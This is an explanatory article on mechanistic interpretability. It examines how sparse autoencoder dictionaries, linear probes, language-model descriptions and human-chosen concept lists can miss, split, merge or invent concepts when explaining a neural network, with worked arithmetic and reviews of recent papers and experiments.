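# How a borrowed dictionary or basis limits what an interpretation can reveal

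## Explaining a model in a vocabulary it did not choose

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, called an activation, and each layer computes a new activation from the earlier ones. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, each activation has 512 entries, none of which is labeled.

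An explanation has to restate a model's activation in other terms, such as "the sentence is in French" or "the sentence mentions a dog". Researchers rarely get those terms from the model itself. They use a dictionary of directions trained on a particular collection of text, a list of properties that people have labelled, or a second language model's description of the activation in English. Each of these is a borrowed vocabulary, meaning one fixed without reference to the concepts that the examined model uses. A concept here is any property of the input that the model represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Problems arise when the model has concepts that the vocabulary lacks.

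### Concepts as directions

An activation with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most work on explaining activations assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space. When the concept is present, the network adds a multiple of that direction to the activation, and the size of the multiple reflects how strongly the concept is present. An activation is then a weighted sum of concept directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish the claim that some concepts are represented this way, which has a good deal of evidence, from the claim that all of them are, which is false for some models.

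Many neurons, the individual units of a network, respond to several unrelated things, contrary to the first guess that each would stand for one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the most influential explanation of this, called superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. With more concepts than that, some directions overlap, so reading off one concept also picks up a little of others. The overlap does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most inputs.

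Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two concepts stored in a single number. Suppose that "in French" adds 1 to the number and "mentions a dog" subtracts 1. Reading a positive value as French and a negative value as a dog fails only on French sentences about dogs, where the number is 0 and both concepts seem absent. If each concept turns up independently on 1% of inputs, this error affects one input in 10,000. But a purely linear readout of the same number never recovers more than half of the variance of either concept, however rare the two are. So a low score from a simple linear detector is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

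### Learning a dictionary

If a model packs its concepts into overlapping directions, researchers have to recover those directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries out of many. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its general form. With the choices that Cunningham and colleagues made for the nonlinearity and the penalty, an SAE computes for an activation x

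z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

and training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder E compares the activation with a set of patterns, one per row. The numbers in b shift the results, and ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so that most entries of z are zero. Each column of the decoder D is a direction, and the reconstructed activation x̂ is the sum of those columns weighted by z, plus a constant c. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the entries of z. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of the directions, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions to compensate. TopK, a common later variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

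A latent is one entry of the learned dictionary, with its direction and its strength on each input. Many papers call it a feature, which presupposes that the entry corresponds to something in the model. The width of a dictionary is its number of latents; Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries with widths from 768 to 98,304 for a single layer of GPT-2 Small. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The residual, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to express. Papers usually summarize it with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared length of the residual, averaged over inputs, divided by the variance of the activations. Other measures, such as loss recovered, are based on the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

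Neither term of the training loss measures what the network does with x afterwards, so a dictionary can achieve a low loss and still leave out what the next layer depends on.

### What gets borrowed

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that most current tools rely on learned dictionaries, directions such as those from probes, or separate models that describe activations in words. Each of these introduces something from outside the model being explained.

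A learned dictionary depends on the data used to train it. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on about 7 million activations from the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, a large public text collection. A concept that hardly occurs in those documents hardly affects the loss, so training is unlikely to produce a latent for it. Often the dictionary was also trained on a different model from the one it is used to explain. Shi and colleagues mention a comparison of concept detectors on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, Google's small open model. The experimenters used a dictionary trained on the base model because none existed for the tuned version.

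When an interpretation starts from a list of concepts, people choose the vocabulary. A researcher names a property, collects labelled examples of it (the probe dataset), and trains a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the label from the activation. The method takes little compute and is often accurate, but as Sharkey and colleagues point out, it can only find concepts that somebody was already looking for and could define well enough to label. Some researchers go further and build the list into the network during training, producing what they call concept bottleneck models. This makes the listed concepts more likely to affect the output, but nobody can be sure of listing all the relevant ones in advance.

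When a language model describes activations, its training and habitual wording shape the description. In patchscopes, researchers insert an activation from one run of a language model into another run, perhaps of a different model, with a prompt designed to draw out what the activation contains. Anthropic's Activation Oracles, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Language models also label the latents in a dictionary, so an interpretation that uses those labels relies on two borrowed vocabularies, the latents and the English descriptions of them. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each latent, then scored the description by how well a language model could use it to predict the latent's activity on other text. Of the first five latents in one dictionary, "legal terms and court case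 references" scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, where 0 would mean no relation.

Some researchers now doubt that interpretation needs a borrowed dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition, so researchers can study networks directly without training a second model to untangle them. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled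 cases.

If this holds up, interpretation no longer needs a borrowed dictionary, though it still relies on borrowed words. Shone and Dunlap open with a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the name John both in questions about who wrote one of the Gospels and in questions about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automatically generated label for the neuron, based on the inputs that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

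### Four ways for an explanation to go wrong

A borrowed dictionary may lack a concept that the model represents. Leask and colleagues recall that a large dictionary contained latents for individual chemical elements that were missing from a smaller one. Someone using the smaller dictionary to explain the model would have found no entry for those elements, and might have concluded that the model did not tell them apart.

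A concept that seems to be missing from a dictionary may instead be split across several latents, which is called feature splitting. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. The larger dictionary loses nothing, but someone looking for a single base64 latent will not find one. Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the affected latent looks correct in every example where it fires. For instance, a latent for words beginning with "e" does not fire on "elephant" because a more specific elephant latent fires instead.

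Leask and colleagues use simple arithmetic to show why training can also merge separate features into one latent. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one per combination, uses only one and so incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, but it has no latent for "blue" on its own.

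Finally, an explanation can report a concept that the model does not use. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable layers with random weights make every pairwise combination of sparse yes-or-no inputs readable. A probe for "in French and mentions a dog" can thus succeed on an untrained layer. Someone with labels can extract this information from the activation even if nothing in the network depends on it.

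This last failure is why "the model represents this" should be kept apart from "the model uses this". A claim of representation only requires showing that the activation helps predict the concept. A claim of use requires an intervention, which changes the activation along the concept's direction and tests whether the output changes as expected. This test can still mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a direction made of two parts. One part carried the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. Swapping in a new value along the combined direction changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using. An intervention can also miss a concept the model does use, because removing it may change nothing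 if the network has redundant pathways.

### Most of the activation, none of the behaviour

A good reconstruction can miss what matters. Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 2), where each axis stands for one concept, and the dictionary contains only the first two axes. Its best reconstruction is (3, 4, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 2). The squared length of the activation is 9 + 16 + 4 = 29 and that of the reconstruction is 25, so the dictionary explains 25/29, or 86%, of the squared length. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is averaged over many inputs, but the arithmetic is similar. If the next layer uses only the third number, it receives 2 from the real activation and 0 from the reconstruction, so the explanation captures none of the behaviour.

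A dictionary with the second and third axes would reconstruct (0, 4, 2). This reconstruction explains 20/29, or 69%, of the variance and captures everything the next layer reads. Anyone choosing by explained variance would still pick the other dictionary, which is useless, because it scores higher on that measure.

A concept missing from the dictionary can be partly captured by an entry for another concept, instead of staying in the residual. Suppose one dictionary entry points along (0, 0.8, 0.6), mostly along the second axis but tilted towards the third. On an input with activation (0, 0, 2), where only the third concept is present, this entry fits the activation with a strength of 1.2. If the entry's label came from inputs where the second concept was strong, the explanation will include a concept that is absent from this input.

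In real models too, a direction can have high variance but little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation's value along that direction, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. When Braun and colleagues instead trained the SAE on the model's output and later activations, it assigned two latents to the direction.

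The survey also describes the reverse case, from work by Gurnee and colleagues. They computed a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary, based on how small changes in the activation affect the chance of producing that word. The part of a concept's activation pattern that 16 of these directions could express accounted for only 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. The exact rates deserve some caution because the models are proprietary and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

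### Is there a right vocabulary?

Calling a concept "missing" or "merged" suggests that there is a correct list to compare with, and researchers disagree about whether there is one. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones, and they doubt that SAEs find such a set. When they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, a latent for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They advise trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition, the premise behind the whole approach, is true or merely useful.

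Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue the other side in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proving that only one efficient dictionary exists under stated conditions. They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. The two new words then save nothing over "tree" and "sidewalk".

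This is compatible with the blue square example, where merging helped, because the better choice depends on the dictionary's size and the penalty on active latents. A dictionary can easily hold nine combined entries, but a hundred colours and a hundred shapes would need 10,000 combined entries, compared with 200 separate ones. Training therefore favours separate entries when the dictionary is too small for the combinations, and merged entries when it has room to spare and the penalty is strong. Peng and colleagues accept that their result depends on choosing the sparsity appropriately, so part of the dispute is about whether SAEs meet that condition in practice.

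The answer changes what an omission means. If there is one right set of features, a dictionary without the chemical elements is unfinished, and a larger or better trained one should supply them. If there are only decompositions that suit a purpose, the same dictionary may be good for studying French grammar but useless for detecting questions about nerve agents. On either view, an experiment can settle whether the next layer uses the third number, because that is a fact about the network.

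## Theory of which concepts a dictionary can recover

Whether a model has one right dictionary depends on how it builds its activations. In symbols, the linear representation hypothesis is

f(x) = Az(x)

where f(x) is the activation for an input x, a list of d numbers. Each column of A is the direction of one concept, and z(x) gives the strength of each of the M concepts in that input. M is much larger than d, but z(x) is sparse, with at most K entries above zero. A researcher sees only f(x) and has to work out both A and z. Besides proving when the answer is unique, Peng and colleagues work out which part of it a dictionary finds when it is too small to hold all M concepts.

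### When only one dictionary fits

When a dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, the same activation can have several descriptions. Suppose an activation has two entries and the dictionary has three directions: east, north and northeast. The point (1, 1) is then one unit east plus one unit north, or about 1.4 units northeast. If each input contains only one concept, only the northeast description is possible. Recovering the concepts also requires directions that differ enough. If "northeast" pointed almost due north, a little noise would make the two hard to tell apart.

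The lower restricted isometry property combines these two requirements. It demands that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. The 2K comes from comparing two descriptions. If z and z′ each have at most K active concepts and produce the same activation, their difference has at most 2K nonzero entries and A turns it into zero. The condition allows this only if the difference is itself zero, so z and z′ are the same. The compass directions pass for K = 1, since any two of them point different ways, and fail for K = 2.

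This determines z when A is known. For A to be unique too, the data must also contain enough combinations of concepts. Every set of K concepts must occur together, and their strengths must vary freely enough that the resulting points don't all lie in a few lower-dimensional subspaces. In Leask and colleagues' example, one direction could stand for every blue square because blue and square were either present or absent. If blueness and squareness vary in strength, the activations spread over a plane, and one direction covers only a line in it.

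Given these conditions, suppose a second dictionary reproduces every activation exactly and passes its own isometry test. Peng and colleagues prove that it cannot use fewer than K active entries. If it has fewer than M entries in total, some input needs at least 2K active ones. If it has the same size and the same limit on active entries as the original, it is the original in a different order. The theorem does not cover larger dictionaries that use K or more entries at a time.

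For almost every choice of directions, shrinking the dictionary far more than doubles the number of active entries needed. A smaller dictionary with M′ entries, where M′ is above d, needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M active entries on some input. With d = 3,072, leaving out a tenth of the entries raises that minimum above 300. These results all assume exact reconstruction, which no real SAE achieves.

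### Which concepts a small dictionary keeps

Nobody knows the number of concepts, M, in a real model, but most dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than that. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a problem of allocating a limited number of latents. Suppose concept i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, always with strength 1 and at right angles to the other concepts. Without a latent for the concept, each occurrence adds 1 to the loss as squared error. With one, each occurrence adds only the sparsity penalty λ. The latent lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), and a second latent for the same concept lowers it no further. The loss is therefore lowest when each of the N most frequent concepts gets one of the N latents.

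"Frequent" here means frequent in the text used to train the dictionary. The following frequencies, per 10,000 inputs, are invented.

| Concept | Web text | Chat transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Sports result | 500 | 50 |
| Product price | 400 | 100 |
| Cooking instruction | 300 | 200 |
| Apology for an earlier mistake | 2 | 400 |

With three latents, a dictionary trained on web text and one trained on chat transcripts both represent prices and cooking. The remaining latent represents sports results in the web dictionary and apologies in the chat dictionary. Someone who uses the web dictionary to explain a chat model will therefore find no latent for apologizing, one of the most common things the model does.

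Tests on web text would give almost no warning that the web dictionary is missing apologies. With λ = 0.1, its loss on web text is 122 per 10,000 inputs, and the missing apologies contribute 2 of that. On chat transcripts, its loss is 435 per 10,000 inputs, and apologies contribute 400. The chat dictionary's loss on the same transcripts is 120.

A wider dictionary would eventually include apologies, but it might have to be much wider. Suppose a concept's frequency is proportional to its frequency rank raised to the power −1.5, the exponent Michaud and colleagues use in a simulation. If one concept is 200 times rarer than another, its rank number is then about 34 times as large, so a dictionary needs about 34 times as many latents to reach it.

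In practice, a concept's strength would matter as well as its frequency, because the squared error grows with the square of the strength. A rare concept with a large effect on the activation could therefore get a latent when a common concept with a small effect does not.

### The recovery principle

Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent belongs to a single concept. Peng and colleagues derive something close to this from weaker conditions, in a result they call the recovery principle. Their dictionary has m latents, fewer than M, and at most K of them can be active at once. Its loss need only be within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. In the data, any two concepts must sometimes occur apart, and strengths must vary over their whole range. The dictionary then recovers every concept with

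pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all concepts ranked below m, and C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the concept and fires on nearly the same inputs.

The proof starts with combinations of concepts. To reconstruct inputs about trees and sidewalks accurately, the dictionary must contain a group of latents that spans almost the same plane as the "tree" and "sidewalk" directions. Inputs about trees and rivers require a similar group for the "tree" and "river" directions. The two planes share only the "tree" direction, so the two groups must share a latent that points in that direction.

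In the example, T(3) is 2 per 10,000 in the web text and 50 per 10,000 in the chat transcripts. In the transcripts, the theorem's guarantee therefore covers apologies, at 400 per 10,000, only if C is 8 or less. Peng and colleagues give no value of C for a real dictionary, so the theorem predicts a pattern but can't be used to calculate how many concepts a given SAE has found.

The guarantee is also weak. If frequency falls with rank to the power −s, with s above 1, the number of guaranteed concepts grows as m to the power 1 − 1/s. For s = 1.5, that is the cube root of the width. In simulations with known concepts, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees. However, the theorem may guarantee even less for real models. In two of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google published for its Gemma models, Michaud and colleagues found that the frequency of latents fell with rank to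 the power −0.57 and −0.74 between ranks 100 and 10,000. If concepts followed the same curve at all ranks, the rare ones would occur more often in total than the common ones, and the theorem would guarantee very little. But latents may be a poor guide to concept frequencies, since splitting and absorption change how often a latent fires.

Hierarchies break one of the conditions, because a dog is always a pet and so "dog" never occurs without "pet". Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. In this version, a large enough dictionary has a latent that fires with the parent and a separate one that fires with each child. But the directions are no longer unique, because one could subtract a little of the "pet" direction from "dog" and raise the strength of "pet" on dog inputs to compensate,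 without changing the activation or which inputs each latent fires on.

What happens to a general concept such as "pet" depends on how many latents the dictionary has for it and its subtypes, "cat" and "dog". With one latent, training finds a blend of "pet", "cat" and "dog" that fires on every pet. With two, it finds "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", which reconstruct everything, but neither fires on all pets. With three, it can separate "pet", "cat" and "dog". So as a dictionary grows, a general concept should disappear and later come back. Peng and colleagues call the blends molecules and the separate concepts atoms.

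### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector, typically for search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings from 13 datasets, and allowed 32 active latents in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest.

If small dictionaries contain the most frequent concepts, their latents should reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by how strongly they fired on the same texts gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Retraining the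 Gemini dictionary with another random seed reproduced 87% of its directions.

In the wider dictionaries, frequent latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. In the dictionaries with 32,768 latents, only 48.5% of latents for Gemini and 38.9% for Nemotron had a match in both larger dictionaries. This is consistent with the theory, which gives no guarantee about rare concepts, but it leaves much of a wide dictionary without support from this test. In one set of simulations with known concepts, 94 to 96% of latents persisted when matched by firing pattern, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The simulated concepts were tidier than real ones are likely to be, so some gap between the simulated and real results is unsurprising.

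For the second test, Peng and colleagues trained 16,384-latent dictionaries on five different mixtures of the datasets. Between 26 and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another mixture. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. Its match rates were mostly 0% and never above 15%, so similarity between the datasets alone does not explain the agreement.

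Eight of the ten pairs of mixtures shared at least one dataset, so most of the comparisons were fairly mild tests. Even so, 41 to 74% of latents had no counterpart in the other dictionary. Some of these mismatches come from the random seed rather than the data. Latents that were frequent in both mixtures were the most likely to match, as the allocation argument predicts.

The third test used labelled hierarchies: the first letters of English words, cities by country and continent, and species by biological group. For each label, Peng and colleagues looked for the single latent that best detected it, as measured by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. Average scores peaked at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies, so the larger dictionaries added narrow concepts without losing broad ones.

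As predicted, a general latent for words beginning with "a" disappeared and then returned as dictionaries grew. Peng and colleagues measured how often the best latent for "a" fired on words beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the 512-latent Gemini dictionary, it fired on 88 to 100% of each group. At 2,048 latents, it still fired on every "ah" word but on only 24 to 39% of the other groups, which had latents of their own. At 131,072, it fired on 93 to 100% of each group again. The dip went away when the researchers allowed 128 active latents in the smaller dictionaries as well, so it may be due more to a tight sparsity limit than to a shortage of latents. Someone who finds no latent for a general concept in a medium-sized dictionary should try a looser limit before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

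When the researchers embedded city names alone, no dictionary had a latent that reliably detected the continent. They got usable results only when they embedded a question about which continent the city is in. A dictionary can only find concepts that are present in the activations, and which concepts are present depends on the question in the input.

These results are good evidence that SAEs agree with one another more than their reputation suggests. They are weaker evidence about chat models, because an embedding model summarizes a whole text in one vector, whereas a chat model computes activations for every token and uses them to predict the next one. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream, the running activation that a language model passes from layer to layer, as the next thing to test. SAEs could also agree partly because their shared training method favors some dictionaries over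 others. None of the three tests checks whether the model uses the concepts that the dictionaries agree on.

### Concepts that form curves

The theory so far gives each concept one direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. Researchers call a curve or surface like this a concept manifold.

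A manifold undermines the allocation argument because extra latents keep reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss fell as they added latents, each covering a shorter arc, and levelled off only after dozens. In a larger simulation, they made the most frequent concept a manifold whose loss fell slowly with each added latent, and left the other concepts as single directions. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million latents were used to represent the manifold.

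Suppose every concept is a manifold, and the loss on each falls as the number of latents representing it to the power −β. Suppose also that concept frequency falls as rank to the power −s. If β is less than s − 1, the number of concepts found grows more slowly than the dictionary's width, as the width to the power (1 + β)/s. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. With that value and s = 1.5, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about five times as many concepts.

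Real concepts may take up fewer latents. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept varied in strength, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension. Heavy tiling should also leave many latents pointing in almost the same direction, but the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined had few of these. Some had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE they inspected, none of those neighbours fired in over 250 million tokens. An SAE for an image model did have many near-duplicates, though these could be simple duplicates rather than the result of tiling. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste many latents on tiling.

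A manifold can be hard to recognize in a dictionary even when it doesn't take up a disproportionate share of the latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, keep the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few concepts but let each concept be a curved surface. An SAE captures a manifold cleanly if a small fixed group of latents can reconstruct all of it. The SAE can also shatter the manifold into patches with a latent for each, or dilute it across many overlapping latents.

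Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, the SAEs diluted the manifolds, using many more latents to reconstruct each one than it had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that responded to the decade. Such a dictionary leaves nothing out, but no latent stands for "year", so someone who reads the latents one at a time may never notice that the model represents time in an orderly way.

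Grouping latents by similarity of direction does not solve this. It failed to recover the right groups in a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together or separately did much better. Applied to a whole dictionary, one such method also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider grouping after the fact a workaround, because latents with mixed roles make the statistics less clear. They also suggest manifolds are one reason two training runs can produce different latents, since there are many equally good ways to cut a curve into pieces.

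Peng and colleagues answer that curves are compatible with atoms. They took twelve month-related latents from the 131,072-latent Gemini dictionary and ran the 366 dates of a year through it. The strengths of those latents, without their directions, were enough to reproduce a curved structure. On this account, the atoms are the months, and the curve appears because neighbouring months fire on some of the same dates.

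Both camps expect a group of latents that overlap along the calendar, but they disagree about whether the basic unit is the individual latent or the group. Comparing dictionaries of different widths could help decide. Larger dictionaries should keep the same twelve latents if months are atoms, but should divide the calendar into finer pieces, perhaps weeks, if an SAE is only tiling a curve. Peng and colleagues chose the twelve latents by inspection from a single dictionary, so their demonstration cannot show which view is right.

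### Noise and rival descriptions

The equation f(x) = Az(x) also assumes that the concepts in an input fix the activation exactly. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, allow the same concepts to produce different activations by chance, and they give a small example of how this can leave the concepts ambiguous. Suppose there are only two possible activations, u and v, and each occurs half the time. One explanation has a concept that always produces u and another that always produces v, each present on half of the inputs. Another has a concept present on three quarters of inputs that produces u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, and a second concept, present on the remaining quarter, that always produces v. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but v identifies its concept with certainty under the first and leaves the two concepts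 equally likely under the second.

Squires and Ravikumar prove that this kind of ambiguity goes away if every candidate explanation shares the same noise process, applied after a step that loses no information, and if the noise never makes two different distributions indistinguishable. The remaining question, as in noiseless models, is whether the assumptions about concepts and directions leave any freedom beyond relabelling. An SAE's unexplained variance can therefore be read as noise or as missing concepts, and the choice depends on an assumption about the noise.

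*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) relaxes the isometry condition to cover only combinations of active sets that occur in the data. The original condition covers every possible set of 2K latents, which nobody could check in a dictionary with thousands of entries. If two SAEs meet the relaxed condition, reconstruct accurately and are trained on enough combinations of concepts, they must have nearly the same directions and nearly the same active latents, up to order and sign. This guarantee holds only for the data on which the condition is met. A dictionary that meets it on web text has no guarantee on chat transcripts, where other latents may fire together.

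Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs, just as the point (1, 1) could be described as either northeast or north plus east. Two explanations can therefore use the same directions but differ in which concepts they identify in a given sentence.

To measure this, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of 4,096-latent SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, matched their latents, and calculated the fraction of latents active in either SAE that were active in both. For ordinary TopK SAEs, this overlap averaged 0.40, although the matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81. Letting latents take negative values raised the overlap to 0.63. Adding a training penalty that pushes the directions of co-active latents apart lowered it to 0.53.

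The last modification was an encoder that refines its answer over five steps. On artificial data with 4,096 known concepts, all three changes together raised the overlap from 0.11 to almost 1. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but also the lowest overlap, 0.38. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap mainly to the difficulty of training the encoder, since it can find consistent answers on the artificial data.

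## Experiments with concept lists written by people

When people choose the concepts in advance, the entries are words such as "bed", "horse" or "striped", and nobody has to work out their meaning afterwards. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach. They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary and require each word to have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user, since any difference would make communication ambiguous. Connecting each word to the network still takes labelled examples, and the choice of examples matters a great deal. Most of the controlled evidence comes from image classifiers built between 2017 and 2022, which are tiny by current standards.

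### Three ways to use a list

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names individual neurons using a dataset of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. The network processes every image, and each neuron produces a coarse map of where it is active. For each neuron, the method picks a threshold that only about 0.5% of the values exceed, enlarges each map to the size of the image, and compares the areas above the threshold with the pixels labelled "horse", "bed" and so on. A concept's score is its intersection over union (IoU), the area that is both active and labelled divided by the area that is either, with both areas summed over the whole dataset. The neuron gets the name of the highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. A neuron that detects something missing from the list therefore gets the name of the best-fitting listed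 concept, or no name.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), published by Kim and colleagues in 2018, starts from a concept instead of a neuron. A researcher trains a linear probe at one layer to tell images with stripes from images without. The direction at right angles to the probe's boundary is the concept activation vector. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the researcher calculates, for each zebra image, whether a small step along this direction would raise the network's zebra output. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which it would. The concept list can be as short as one concept, but each concept needs labelled examples.

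Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, build the concept list into the network. One part of the network turns an image x into scores c = φ(x), one for each listed concept, and a second part predicts the class from those scores alone, y = ψ(c). Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the classes. In the standard example, the model predicts a bird's species from 112 labelled attributes. If ψ is linear, each prediction is a weighted sum of concept scores, and a user who spots a wrong score can correct it and see how the prediction changes. Some later methods use image-text encoders to supply the concept names automatically, which reduces labelling, but the vocabulary still comes from outside the model.

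### One classifier, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the model and method fixed and changed the probe dataset. The model was a ResNet18, a small image network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both belong to Broden, the collection researchers most often use as a source of probe data.

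Network Dissection named 123 neurons with both datasets. Of these, 60 got very different names according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. Four examples show the range, with IoU scores in brackets.

| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
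| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |

ADE20k has a label for buses, and another neuron received it, so a missing label can't explain why neuron 257 was named "tent". The neuron's score for "tent" is barely above the threshold. The area where the neuron was active and the image was labeled "tent" made up only 4.2% of the area where either was true. With a stricter threshold, the neuron would have had no name from ADE20k, so some of the disagreement comes from accepting weak matches.

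Alternatively, each of these neurons may respond to several things, with each dataset revealing a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both of their names. The check is not conclusive, because IoU depends on how common each thing is in the dataset. Suppose a neuron fires on every pool table and every horse, and a dataset contains 100 pool tables and 2 horses of equal size. The score for "horse" is then 2/102, or about 0.02, which is below the threshold even though the neuron fires on every horse.

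The researchers also tried a method that doesn't use the network's internals. It fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from each image's concept labels, with a penalty that favours short formulas. With labels from ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With labels from Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". For a corn field, the ADE20k formula included "field" and "plant", while the Pascal formula included "dog" and "tire".

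Even if Pascal's concept list were perfect, its images might have been unsuitable for explaining the classifier. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to copy the original predictions. The new layer could use all of the network's visual features, not only the labelled concepts, yet it matched just 75.7% of predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. Unlike a completeness score, which measures how much of a model's behaviour the listed concepts recover, this test does not use the concept list. Some of the shortfall may come from a lack of examples, since a 60% training split of Pascal leaves about 6,000 images for 365 classes. In the same test on the bird model, whose probe images resembled its training images, the new layer matched 89.3% of predictions.

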